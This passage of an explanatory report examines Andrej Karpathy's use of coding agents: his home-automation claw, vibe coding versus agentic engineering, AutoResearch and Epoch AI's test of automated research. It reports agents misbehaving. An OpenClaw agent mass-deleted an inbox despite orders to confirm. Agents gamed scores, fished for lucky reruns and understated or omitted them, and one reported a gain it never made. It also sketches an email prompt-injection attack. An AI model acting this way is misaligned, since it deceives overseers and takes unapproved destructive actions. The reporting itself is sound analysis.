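Karpathy did not hold to the idea consistently. He qualified even his original remark to Guo with "to some extent". Later in the conversation, he said that the models were still rough and that going too far ahead with them was "net not useful". He connected their uneven skill, or jaggedness, with the way companies train them, which a user cannot fix with a better instruction file. He then offered two explanations for why agents could not yet be left alone: "it doesn't fully work or it's a skill issue". He added that it's hard to tell, according to the No Priors transcript.

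Karpathy's clearest concession about the limits of agents concerned microGPT, his 200-line program that trains a small language model and leaves out all the code for speed. He had asked an agent to write such a program and said "it can't do it", although it fully understood his version once he had written it. A lack of skill in instructing the agent is an unlikely explanation, because he has spent years reducing neural networks to their simplest form. He also concluded from the February experiment that agents were very good at implementing a well-described idea but did not come up with good ones.

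### Dobby, the claw that ran his house

Karpathy's favourite example of a macro-action outside programming was turning off the lights. In January he had spent about a week on what he called a claw, an agent that keeps running between conversations and can act without a new request. He named it Dobby the Elf Claw.

The term comes from OpenClaw, a free program by Steinberger that first appeared in November 2025. Less than three months later, 196,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it, according to Willison (2026), and in February OpenAI hired Steinberger. But Dobby may not have run on OpenClaw. *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a February post in which Karpathy wrote that he was "a bit sus'd" to run OpenClaw. He liked the look of NanoClaw, a smaller alternative whose core of about 4,000 lines was short enough for him to read. He was still undecided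 about his setup.

The project began when Karpathy told the agent that he thought he had Sonos speakers at home and asked it to find them. It scanned the addresses of the devices on his home network and found the speakers, which had no password. It then searched the web for the commands they accept and asked whether he wanted to try them. He asked it to play something in the study, and music came out. This took about three prompts.

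The agent did the same for the lights and built a page from which he could control them. Dobby eventually also ran the heating and air conditioning, the shades, the pool, the spa and the security system, so Karpathy could stop using six apps. If he wrote on WhatsApp that it was sleepy time, Dobby turned off all the lights.

He explained how the outdoor camera's images were processed, but not how the agent had connected the camera. One program detected changes in the image, and a Qwen vision model analyzed the video only after a change, which avoided running the model on hours of unchanged footage. Dobby would then send him a photograph and a message that a FedEx truck had just pulled up. The camera dashboard from his February post also used a Qwen model, so it was probably part of the same system.

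The missing password made all this easy, but any other program on his network could have done the same just as easily. Karpathy drew a different lesson, that apps for such devices perhaps shouldn't exist and that manufacturers should publish the commands and let agents use them. He admitted that his own version still took some vibe coding that most people would not do, but he expected that need to disappear within one to three years.

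Karpathy did not give Dobby access to his email or calendar. He said he was "still a little bit suspicious" of such new and rough software and did not want to give it full access to his digital life. He said the main reason was probably security and privacy, and another was that other projects had distracted him.

There were good reasons for suspicion. Krebs on Security (2026) reported two weeks before the interview that Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it mass-delete messages from her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. An agent with access to email also meets all three conditions of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": it can see private data, it reads text from strangers, and it can send messages out. A stranger could therefore write an email with hidden instructions for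 the agent to forward the owner's bank statements. Dobby's control of the lights exposed less private data, although giving an agent control of a security system is also risky.

Despite his caution about email, Karpathy wrote on X on 31 March that he had tried a command-line tool for Gmail and Google Calendar a few days earlier. He did not say whether Dobby was involved. The tool relied on axios, a very common piece of web software, and attackers had just published a malicious version of axios. Karpathy had installed a safe version, but he wrote that he would have been "pwned", meaning hacked, if he had installed it that day.

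### "AI psychosis" and the 16-hour days

Karpathy told Guo that he was often in a "state of AI psychosis", a phrase that headlines soon repeated. He was describing restlessness and excitement, rather than the phrase's usual meaning of delusions that develop or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot. He was excited because individuals could suddenly achieve so much more and nobody knew where the limit was, and he worried about missing out. He saw other people's ideas on X, which all sounded good, and felt "extremely nervous" if he was not at the forefront. He also called his week with Dobby a period of "claw psychosis".

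His two governing ideas probably made this worse, because treating unused tokens as a waste left him no good time to stop, and treating every failure as a skill issue meant he always had something to improve. He said the work was addictive because getting better at it kept opening up new possibilities. The agents' manner also affected him. Claude seemed to him more enthusiastic about his good ideas than his half-baked ones, and he noticed that he was trying to earn its praise, "which is really weird". Codex struck him as dry and uninterested in what they were building.

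The 16-hour figure comes from Guo, who recalled finding Karpathy absorbed in something at the office. By her account, he said he had to code for 16 hours a day, then said that "code" was no longer the right verb and that he was expressing his will to his agents. Karpathy did not correct her, but this is a remembered remark, not a record of his hours, and it doesn't include how many agents he had running. At the pace of ten checkouts and 2.2 minutes each, a 16-hour day would produce about 430 finished tasks, and Karpathy did not claim output near that level.

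## How did he move from "vibe coding" to "agentic engineering"?

Karpathy coined "vibe coding" in early February 2025, in a post on X that he later called a throwaway tweet. He had been using Composer, a feature of the code editor Cursor, with Anthropic's Sonnet model, dictating his requests so that he barely touched the keyboard. In the post, which Willison reproduced, Karpathy described working in a way where you "forget that the code even exists". He asked for trivial changes, such as halving the padding on a sidebar, because he was too lazy to find the line. He accepted every edit without reading the diff, the list of lines that a change adds or removes. When an error message appeared, he pasted it back in without comment. If that didn't help, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away.

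Karpathy thought vibe coding was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". He also admitted that the code grew beyond his usual comprehension, which matters little in a program that will soon be discarded.

In March 2025 Karpathy wrote, in a reply that Willison also preserved, that he rarely went "full out vibe coding". More often he still looked at the code, added complexity slowly and asked questions until he understood the pieces. He used the term only for times when he felt like the dog in a popular GIF, which wags its tail over a car engine with no idea what it is doing, and he gave the example of an iPhone app he had made the night before.

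### How the term lost its meaning

By the time of that reply, many people were calling any code written by a model "vibe coding". Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, objected that this diluted the term and gave a false impression of what careful programmers could do with AI. He called it software development if a programmer had read the code, tested it and could explain it to somebody else, even if a model had written every line. He did not object to vibe coding itself, and had published more than 80 experiments made that way.

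A week later, Fortune's *Silicon Valley CEO says vibe coding lets 10 engineers do the work* (2025) gave a good example of what bothered him. It reported that, according to Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, a quarter of the firm's current start-ups had used language models to write 95 percent of their code. That figure would include a company whose engineers read every line the models wrote, although they would not be vibe coding in Karpathy's sense.

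Willison blamed people who had not read as far as the mention of throwaway projects at the end of Karpathy's post. He was still defending the original definition in May, when he called it "a hill I am willing to die on" in a remark that Reece (2025) reposted, but he did not prevail. Collins, the dictionary publisher, made "vibe coding" its word of the year for 2025 (宝玉, 2026, *Karpathy 最新访谈*).

Karpathy had also begun to use "vibe coding" more loosely. In his December 2025 review of the year, he applied the term to nanochat's tokenizer, even though he had tested it too carefully to have forgotten that the code existed. *vibecoding explained*, a hostile commentary by lngnmn2, quotes another passage from the review, in which Karpathy wrote that vibe coding also let trained professionals write software "that would otherwise never be written".

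### A name for the professional version

People now used "vibe coding" for nearly all coding with AI, so those who used agents for serious work wanted a different name. In *Vibe engineering* (October 2025), Willison suggested the title phrase, partly because he liked the mismatch between the two words. He had previously tried to popularize "AI-assisted programming", "with approximately zero success".

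Karpathy adopted the term "agentic engineering" on 4 February 2026, as people marked the anniversary of his vibe coding post. gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reproduces what he wrote. A year earlier, he said, the models were so limited that vibe coding was mostly for fun, and "it almost worked". Now professionals were starting to work through agents routinely, though "with more oversight and scrutiny", to gain leverage without lowering the quality of their software. Many people had proposed names for this way of working, and "agentic engineering" was his "current favorite".

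He calls the work "agentic" because 99 percent of the time the programmer is directing and overseeing agents rather than writing code directly. He calls it "engineering" because it takes expertise, which a person can learn and improve.

Karpathy did not claim to have coined "agentic engineering", and he probably didn't. Osmani (2026) published *Agentic Engineering* on the same day, and complained that "vibe coding" had become a "suitcase term" for everything from a weekend hack to a disciplined workflow. Later that month, Willison began a collection of "Agentic Engineering Patterns".

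The 99 percent figure is hard to take literally, because nine days earlier Karpathy had put the agents' share of his own coding at 80 percent. He also sets a goal in the post without saying how much oversight it requires or how anyone would know that quality had not suffered.

### The Sequoia talk

Karpathy said more about this on 20 April 2026 at AI Ascent, a Sequoia Capital event in San Francisco. The firm hosted more than 150 founders and researchers there, according to its *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). The half-hour conversation appeared on 30 April on the firm's podcast, *Training Data*. Stephanie Zhan, a partner at Sequoia, asked him how vibe coding and agentic engineering differ.

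Karpathy said vibe coding raises the floor because everyone can now make some software, which he called amazing. He said agentic engineering is about "preserving the quality bar" that professional programmers already had to meet. Programmers who use agents are still not allowed to introduce security holes. "You're still responsible for your software, just as before", he said, and the question is whether you can go faster.

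Zhan advertised the talk with the slogan, reproduced by traeai, that vibe coding raised the floor and agentic engineering raises the ceiling. Karpathy did speak of a very high ceiling, but he meant how much the best people could speed up. He thought they sped up by far more than a factor of ten, and offered no measurement. Speed and quality are separate claims, since a team could save a lot of time by lowering its standards. Analytics Drift's headline, *Karpathy Declares Vibe Coding Obsolete, Introduces Agentic Engineering at Sequoia AI Ascent*, went further than the slogan and is wrong, because Karpathy described vibe coding as something for everyone and said he was still doing it.

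Karpathy wanted people to stay in charge of the specification, the document that sets out what the software must do. The agent can help write it and then fill in the details. His example was the tensor, a grid of numbers used in neural networks. He no longer remembers whether a particular library calls a setting "dim" or "axis", because the agent handles such details. But he still needs to know that some operations give him a new view of the same numbers in memory, while others make a copy. A needless copy of a ten-gigabyte tensor takes up another ten gigabytes. Someone has to know to check for this, because the program still gives the right answer and a test that checks only answers will pass.

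This is roughly what he meant by his closing line, which he credited to a tweet: "You can outsource your thinking, but you can't outsource your understanding." He said he was becoming the bottleneck because he had to know what he was trying to build and why before he could direct an agent.

Karpathy came closest to describing a practical test of agentic engineering when he talked about hiring. He would have a candidate use agents to build a large project, such as a copy of Twitter, and make it secure. Then he would have ten Codex agents try to break the finished site, and they should fail. This checks the result without relying on the candidate's account of how carefully they worked. It would find security holes, but it wouldn't detect working code that nobody will be able to change later.

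### One payment form, built both ways

Karpathy had already vibe coded an app that handled money. In the spring of 2025, going by the date in gu-log (2026), he built MenuGen, a web app that generates pictures of dishes from a photograph of a restaurant menu. He writes in *Vibe coding MenuGen* that Cursor and Claude produced all of the code and that he didn't really know how the app worked. Customers signed in with a Google account and bought credits through the payment company Stripe, and he kept a markup of 10 percent.

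Claude's first version of the payment code matched each payment to a customer by email address. If someone signed in with a work address and then typed a private one into Stripe's form, the program would find no account under the private address. Stripe would take the money, but the customer would get no credits. A developer who tried the form once, with the same address in both places, would have seen it work.

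Karpathy spotted the problem and pointed it out, and Claude rewrote the code so that a unique user ID travelled with each payment. So even his showpiece of vibe coding needed a moment of engineering. Built strictly in each of the two ways, the form would look something like this:

| | Vibe coding | Agentic engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the specification? | The person asks for a page that sells credits, and the agent decides the rest | The person and the agent write it together, and it requires a permanent user ID on every payment |
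| Who reads the code? | Nobody | The person, at least where the code handles money |
| What is tested? | One purchase by the developer | Also two different email addresses, a declined card, a payment notice that arrives twice, and a forged notice |
| Who answers for a fault? | The person who put the form online, who can only ask the agent to try again | The same person, who knows how the payment should work and can look for the fault |

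Whoever runs a vibe-coded site is still responsible for it, since a customer who paid and got nothing will complain to them, but a vibe coder is less able to fix the problem. After building MenuGen, Karpathy concluded that vibe coding a full web app was "not a good idea for anything of actual importance".

He retold the email story at Sequoia as an example of a mistake that agents "still" make. Claude 3.7 had made that mistake about a year earlier, while elsewhere in the talk he was discussing Opus 4.7. The story illustrates well the judgement a person has to supply, but it is poor evidence of how often an agent would have made the same mistake in April 2026.

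Vibe coding and agentic engineering are hardest to tell apart when it comes to reading the code. The *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* lists inspecting diffs among an agentic engineer's duties, along with writing tests and managing permissions. An AI model wrote that list, and Karpathy read it over before publishing it. On stage, he spoke of specifications, design and "a little bit of oversight", but never said that somebody must read every line.

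Willison had drawn his boundary there, but a year later he no longer kept to it. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admitted that he had stopped reviewing every line that agents wrote, even for production software. He compared this to working in a large company, where he would use another team's image-resizing service without reading its code. The comparison made him uneasy, because that team has a reputation to protect and "Claude Code does not have a professional reputation!" He also saw that each time unread code turned out fine, he became more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment.

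### Did his own projects meet the standard?

Karpathy's own projects mostly did not meet the standard of agentic engineering, and the hobby projects did not have to. For the camera dashboard of February 2026, he mentioned reading the agent's report but not its code. He did ask for tests, which goes beyond what he described in the original vibe coding post. Karpathy said that Dobby, the agent that ran his house, also involved some vibe coding. By Willison's standard, this is fine for a personal tool whose bugs hurt only its owner, although Dobby is a less clear case because it controlled the security system. His work on nanochat fits agentic engineering best, because he gave agents clear, limited tasks and checked the results.

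At Sequoia he openly described trusting the agents more and more after December. "And then I was vibe coding", he said, which got a laugh. He added that his folder of side projects was full and that he was "just vibe coding all the time". A separate transcript, *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026), has the same words. The edited version on his blog omits the first remark and changes the second to "I was coding all the time". He had asked a model to remove filler words and correct transcription errors, so the model probably made the change and he missed it.

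The lost word affects how much weight his testimony about December deserves. He said he couldn't remember when he had last corrected an agent, which is impressive if he was checking the code but much less so if he was vibe coding. He told Zhan that when he did look at the code, it sometimes gave him "a little bit of a heart attack" (as quoted by Dubach) because it was bloated and full of copied passages. His experience is good evidence that agents could produce programs that ran and did what he wanted. He also said that professionals could go faster without lowering their standards ("spoiler: you can"), but he gave no example of this from his own work.

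### Claude as a member of the team

By June 2026, Karpathy wanted more of the throwaway software he had started with. In a comment on Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 model, which Willison quoted on 9 June, he wrote that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap" and that his demand for it was growing substantially. He listed dashboards, explainers and single-use apps.

The same month, he described Claude as a member of an organisation's team and called this the third redesign of how people use language models. In both vibe coding and agentic engineering, one person gives the instructions and, at least in agentic engineering, answers for the result. A team member would presumably take requests from several people, so it would be less obvious who had to check its work. If one colleague asked Claude for the form, another asked for the sign-in page, and Claude matched payments by email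 address, each could reasonably think the other was checking its work.

Someone replied to Karpathy that others had already built this. Claws such as OpenClaw had been taking requests through messaging apps for months, though usually for a single owner. As with "agentic engineering", Karpathy was describing something other people were already doing.

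## What did AutoResearch show about agents working without a person?

In March 2026, in a project he called AutoResearch, Karpathy had an agent work alone on his training code for nanochat for about two days. Its changes cut nanochat's training time by 11 percent. Two attempts in early February to have agents improve nanochat by themselves had failed. The job was much narrower this time, because the agent had one score to improve and a program checked every edit against it.

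### The loop

The public version is small enough to describe in full. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, lists three files that matter:

- program.md holds the instructions, in ordinary English. The person edits this file and the agent reads it.
- train.py holds the model, the optimizer and the training loop. The agent edits this file and may change anything in it.
- prepare.py downloads the training text, builds the tokenizer and scores the finished model. Nobody edits it.

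The score, val_bpb (validation bits per byte), measures how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data, and lower is better. A byte is eight bits, so a model that scores 1 predicts well enough to compress the text to an eighth of its size. Counting per byte keeps the score comparable between models that split text into tokens of different lengths.

Suppose the current train.py scores 0.990 (the numbers in this example are invented). The agent reads the instructions, the code and the earlier results, and decides to raise the learning rate, which makes each correction to the model larger. It edits that line and starts a five-minute training run, which scores 0.987. Lower is better, so the agent keeps the edit, and 0.987 becomes the score to beat. Next it adds a layer to the model. The larger model takes longer over each step, so it gets through less text in five minutes, and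 it scores 0.991. The agent goes back to the 0.987 version and tries something else.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. Karpathy tells users to disable the harness's permission requests before they start. Otherwise, an agent that asks for permission to run a program during the night may have to wait until morning for an answer.

The fixed five-minute limit prevents the unfair comparison from his eight-agent experiment in February, because a larger network now has to improve results enough to make up for its slower training. But results from different computers are not comparable, since a faster chip does more in five minutes. A reader on Hacker News worried that on small machines the limit favours tiny models of about 10 million parameters, which may behave differently from larger ones.

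### The first long run

Karpathy used a private version of the program for the first long run, on a 12-layer nanochat model. Kahn (2026) reported in *The Karpathy Loop*, for Fortune, that the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Karpathy then applied the helpful changes to a 24-layer model.

Karpathy measured the benefit by "time to GPT-2", which is how long eight Nvidia H100 chips take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists the records up to 9 March, and he reported the table's last record on Hacker News.

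| Date in 2026 | Main change | Found by | Training time | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Starting point | | 3.04 hours | |
| 2 February | Faster, less precise arithmetic | Karpathy | 2.91 hours | 4% |
| 5 February | Larger batches of text | Karpathy | 2.76 hours | 5% |
| 3 March | A better dataset | A contributor, ddudek | 2.02 hours | 27% |
| 9 March | First AutoResearch run | The agent | 1.80 hours | 11% |
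| By 20 March | Second AutoResearch run | The agent | 1.65 hours | 8% |

The agent's two rounds produced bigger gains than both of Karpathy's own February improvements. But the biggest gain came from a person who tried a different dataset, after Karpathy had tried several without success. The agent could not have found this in the public version of AutoResearch, because the dataset is chosen in the file it is not allowed to edit.

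Karpathy had tuned this code by hand for months, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, and the agent found things he had missed. He mentioned two of them on No Priors. He had forgotten to apply weight decay, which keeps a model's numbers from growing too large, to a group of numbers called the value embeddings. He had also poorly set the Adam optimizer's "betas", which control how much weight earlier gradients get in each correction. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) reports another, a missing multiplier in attention, the part of the model that determines which earlier words matter for the next one.

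An expert would recognise all of these as oversights once someone pointed them out. They are hard to find by hand because the settings affect one another. For example, the best betas may change once the weight decay is right, and few people have the patience to retest everything.

### How much of it was luck?

The agent keeps any edit that gets a lower score, but scores also vary by chance. One reader noticed that the last "improvement" in the project's published chart was a change of the random seed from 42 to 137. The seed determines the random numbers that training starts with, so the score had fallen by chance.

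Even if every edit were useless, the first would have a one in two chance of beating the starting score. The second would have a one in three chance of beating both earlier scores, the third one in four, and so on. Over 700 edits these chances add up to about six, so the agent would report about six improvements without having improved anything. It found about 20, which is too many to be luck alone, though a few may well have been luck.

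The test on the larger model is better evidence. Karpathy trained it five times with the changes, and it averaged 0.269 on the 22 tests, above the 0.2565 needed to beat GPT-2. With the previous record's code, three of seven runs had fallen short of 0.2565. The new runs also used about 8 percent less text per parameter, which accounts for most of the time saved. So the changes did improve nanochat. A reader in a later Hacker News thread asked whether they were useful more broadly or just "industrialized overfitting" to one model, one dataset and one type of chip. The leaderboard doesn't test that, because the model, dataset and chip stayed much the same apart from the model's size.

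METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counts the nanochat speedup among the anecdotes about agents accelerating AI research (METR, 2026). Calling it an anecdote seems fair, since it comes from one project with one owner.

### The Liquid experiment

Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, soon tried the method. According to Kahn, he first let it run overnight on a model trained on company data, where 37 experiments brought a 19 percent gain. He then used it on Liquid, software unrelated to training models. Liquid is a template engine he created in 2005 that combines a shop's page designs with its products and prices to make web pages.

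*Shopify/liquid* (Willison, 2026) describes how Lütke wrote an instruction file and a small script that ran the tests and reported the speed. About 120 automated experiments led to a pull request (a proposed set of changes) with 93 commits, or saved steps. On the benchmark, Liquid read and filled in templates 53 percent faster and created 61 percent fewer objects in memory.

The changes were small. Rosa Del Mar (2026), a news digest, gives an example from the part of Liquid that searches a template for the markers around its commands. The agent replaced a pattern-matching tool with a plain search for a single byte, which was about 40 percent faster and cut the total reading time by about 12 percent. No customer would ask for such a change, and a programmer could spend an afternoon on one and find that it made no difference.

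Liquid also had 974 unit tests. An edit that broke any of them was rejected before the benchmark started, according to DEV Community. Without the tests, the agent could have made Liquid faster by leaving out something that shops need.

The 53 percent comes from the pull request, and Willison wrote about it only two days after the work began. It is unclear whether Shopify later merged the changes or whether they held up in live shops. The benchmark used a real shop theme with realistic data, but merchants have written many other themes. Lütke himself thought the result was probably somewhat overfit.

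### What the loop needs

Karpathy wrote that an agent swarm could use the method to improve "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", or one with a substitute that is faster to evaluate, such as a smaller model. The claim is very broad, but it excludes the many metrics that can't be evaluated efficiently either way.

For example, the owner of the online shop with the missing product could have an agent work on reducing page load time, because a script can measure that in seconds. The owner could not do the same with monthly sales, which are just as objective, because each experiment would take a month and 700 of them would take 58 years. There is no score for how pleasant the new wish list is to use, unless somebody invents a substitute.

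The search also needs limits. In an article that Kahn cites, the analyst Janakiram MSV named the method "the Karpathy Loop" and listed its parts as a single file the agent can change, a single metric and a fixed time per experiment. Limiting the agent to one file lets a person read what changed. The agent is also instructed not to change the scoring code, which is meant to stop it from lowering its score by rewriting the test.

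Even then, the agent may improve the number without improving what it is meant to measure. Karpathy has warned that a system like this will overfit its metric. For example, an agent told to make the shop's pages load faster could remove the product photos. If the owner then added a test for photos, the agent might shrink them until the products were too small to see.

Anthropic saw agents game their score while researching how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The score measured how much of the strong model's ability their method brought out. On maths and coding problems, the agents found ways to score well without using the weak supervision at all. Anthropic let them submit unlimited answers, which made the gaming worse, but a cap helped only when it was extremely strict, at around 10 submissions in hundreds of hours of work. AutoResearch depends on frequent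 scoring, since an agent limited to 10 scores could hardly have found 20 improvements.

A sensible precaution is to keep a second test that the agent never sees and to use it rarely. Karpathy's runs on the 24-layer model partly served this purpose. For Liquid, the equivalent would be a set of shop themes that were not in the benchmark.

### Was it research or tuning?

The most common criticism was that the agent had only adjusted hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that somebody chooses before training begins. Software that searches for good values has existed for years. Bayesian optimization, for example, uses the results so far to estimate which values are worth trying next. The Hacker News user abeppu pointed out that the improvements in Karpathy's chart were "all basically hyperparameter changes", and asked how the agent compared with such search software given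 the same number of five-minute runs.

Karpathy replied that an agent can rewrite any of the code, can learn from each result before it chooses the next experiment, and doesn't need a person to set up the search. He called neural architecture search, an older way to automate the design of models, "totally useless by comparison". But he conceded that the agent, left to itself, mostly tuned existing settings, and he had briefly considered calling the project "autotune". He said the agent seemed "cagy" and "scared" when a problem was too open-ended.

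*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) made the comparison that abeppu wanted. It tested nine search methods on Karpathy's task, with 24 hours for each and three repetitions. When every method had to choose from the same fixed list of settings, the older methods beat the language models. An agent that could edit the code, as in AutoResearch, came close to the best older methods, but they reached a similar result about four times faster. The language models in the main comparison were fairly small, with 27 billion parameters, so Claude or Codex might have done better. The older methods also benefited from a person having already chosen which settings to search. Still, they seem more efficient than an agent for plain tuning.

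The case for agents therefore rests on changes that go beyond adjusting existing settings. In the second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for inspiration in modded-nanogpt, a project in which people compete to train a small model as fast as possible. The agent did a lot more tuning, but it also wrote new parts for the model, some of which helped. "These are not just hyperparameters, they are new PyTorch code", he wrote. A tuning program can't do that, although the agent was borrowing from people who had already solved a similar problem.

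People have found much larger improvements in that contest. Muon, an optimizer that came out of original research there in 2024, cut training time by 21 percent on its own, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. AutoResearch's train.py already uses Muon, so the agent started with that improvement.

Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran agents on a similar speed contest in May, saw the same caution in how the agents organised their notes. The company let them choose the structure and showed them an example folder layout. The agents copied the example almost exactly and left some folders empty.

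Karpathy thought the lack of novel research was "half capability issue and half skill issue", and he had some early success with a "chief scientist" agent that read papers and planned experiments for others to run. He expected every leading AI company, including Anthropic, which he later joined, to build something like AutoResearch. He admitted this would be much more complex at their scale, but called it "just engineering".

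### Epoch AI's test

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published in October 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, reports a test of whether agents could invent a new training method, with far more freedom than AutoResearch gives them. It is the best evidence so far on the half of Karpathy's explanation that concerns capability. Epoch chose a recent method by human researchers, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access. They had to invent a method that improved on a strong existing one, and Epoch compared their gains with those of SDPO.

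On a generous reading, Sol recovered 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But its method made training slower, and when Epoch compared results after similar training times, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model reported one.

When they got stuck, both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, doing on purpose what AutoResearch's agent did with its random seed. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Epoch's staff had to check every result, so the agents saved them less work than 3,000 hours of unattended research might suggest.

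Newer models did better, but they probably had prior knowledge of SDPO, the original method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial copy of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account of the work, though it had searched the code for the name. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper. The agents therefore had difficulty making a known idea work, as well as inventing the method.

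This evidence comes from one method and a handful of models, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. But a separate study, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, supports the same conclusion. Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

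## What changed in the models in late 2025, and was it sudden?

Between 12 November and 18 December 2025, three companies released six models that could run a coding agent. The new models were better at long tasks than the summer's models, but the measurements fit fast, steady progress better than a jump in December. Steady progress can still feel sudden, because a small gain in reliability may be enough for an agent to start saving a programmer time instead of wasting it.

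### Six releases in five weeks

| Date in 2025 | Model | What its maker claimed about long or difficult tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | "More persistent" on complex tasks |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 (Google) | Google's best model so far for agentic coding |
| 19 November | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | Worked for more than 24 hours on some tasks in OpenAI's own tests |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Runs longer and needs less intervention |
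| 11 December | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Stays coherent across hundreds of thousands of tokens |
| 18 December | GPT-5.2-Codex (OpenAI) | Keeps track of large rewrites even when attempts fail |

Four of the six models came out in November. If Karpathy meant new models by "specifically this last December", only GPT-5.2 and its Codex version match that date.

The companies' claims about their models are advertising, and the two most concrete ones describe very different lengths of work. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reported runs of more than a day but did not say how often they succeeded. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* quoted an early customer who praised consistent performance through 30-minute sessions, about as long as Karpathy's camera dashboard took.

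The gains on the standard coding test were modest. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix 500 problems reported in real software projects. GPT-5 had solved 72.8 percent of them. GPT-5.1 solved 76.3 percent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025), and GPT-5.2 reached 80.0 percent a month later. Google reported 76.2 percent for Gemini 3 in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, by Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025). The best earlier model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, had already solved 77.2 percent. Opus 4.5, the best model of the autumn, beat it by 4.3 points, reducing the failures from about 23 problems in a hundred to about 19.

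GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made one larger gain, on a set of freelance programming jobs called SWE-Lancer. It scored 79.9 percent, while GPT-5.1-Codex, the model it replaced after less than a week, scored 66.3 percent. But OpenAI ran the new model at a higher effort setting, so some of the gain came from longer reasoning.

### Training on answers a machine can check

Much of this progress came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that was more than a year old. A model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

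For example, a company could give the model the bug that kept the online shop from showing its last product, and let it make 16 attempts at a fix. If the tests pass after five of them, the training adjusts the model's numbers to make runs like those five more likely. The company repeats this with a great many other tasks, and nobody has to write a correct solution or grade an attempt by hand.

The reward comes at the end of the run, so the model is rewarded whether it finds the right fix at once or gets there after a mistake. For example, it may add one to the page count, see a test fail, and round up instead. Rewarding that run teaches the model to read the error message and try again. Some of the "tenacity" Karpathy described in his February post probably came from this.

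Willison's *2025* (2025) traces the method's rise to September 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 models. In a May 2026 talk, quoted in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes via Simon Willison* (2026), he said that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 on this kind of training and that "the real news from November was that the coding agents got good". The training was gradual, although users only see its effects when a company releases a model.

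In April 2026, Karpathy gave two reasons why AI had improved faster at coding than at other tasks: machines can check code, and code is commercially valuable. Automatic checking makes the training possible, and companies are willing to pay for that training because code is valuable. Sudoku puzzles are easy to check, but few businesses would buy a model to solve them. Advice on whether to open a second shop is worth a lot, but no test can check it, and the owner may not know for years whether it was right.

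METR's results a year later fit the first reason. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Commercial value is harder to test because companies do not publish how they divide their training budgets. Neither reason explains the timing, since code was as checkable and valuable in June 2025 as in December.

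### Working past the end of the context window

A second change concerned compaction, the summarising of older events that lets an agent carry on when a session outgrows the context window.

Summarising old turns automatically was not new either. On the day GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out, Willison noted that Claude Code already did it and that Hacker News readers were confused about what OpenAI had added. OpenAI pointed to training, describing the model as its first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows", which would let it work coherently over millions of tokens.

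Practice at this might matter because the risk of losing information accumulates with each summary. Suppose a job fills the window ten times, and one early decision has to survive every summary, such as the shop's rule that prices in euros are always rounded up. Using invented percentages, if each summary keeps the rule 90 percent of the time, the rule survives all ten only 35 percent of the time. If that rate rises to 99 percent, the rule survives all ten 90 percent of the time. OpenAI ran all its published coding tests of the model with compaction switched on, so they don't measure how much compaction contributed.

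GPT-5.2 also got much better at using what was still in its context window. In one of OpenAI's tests, eight identical requests are hidden in a long conversation full of similar ones, and the model has to repeat its answer to, say, the fifth. A coding agent makes the same kind of mistake this test measures when it confuses the fifth version of a file with the third. In conversations of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.1 scored 29.6 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 77.0 percent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). This is the largest gain in any of these announcements that bears on long coding sessions, and it came in December.

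The improvement in handling long texts was not general, though. On another of OpenAI's tests, made up of questions about long collections of web pages, the score at a similar length rose from 89.5 to 89.8 percent. A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) promised further improvements in compaction and better results on large rewrites.

### The harness and the model improved together

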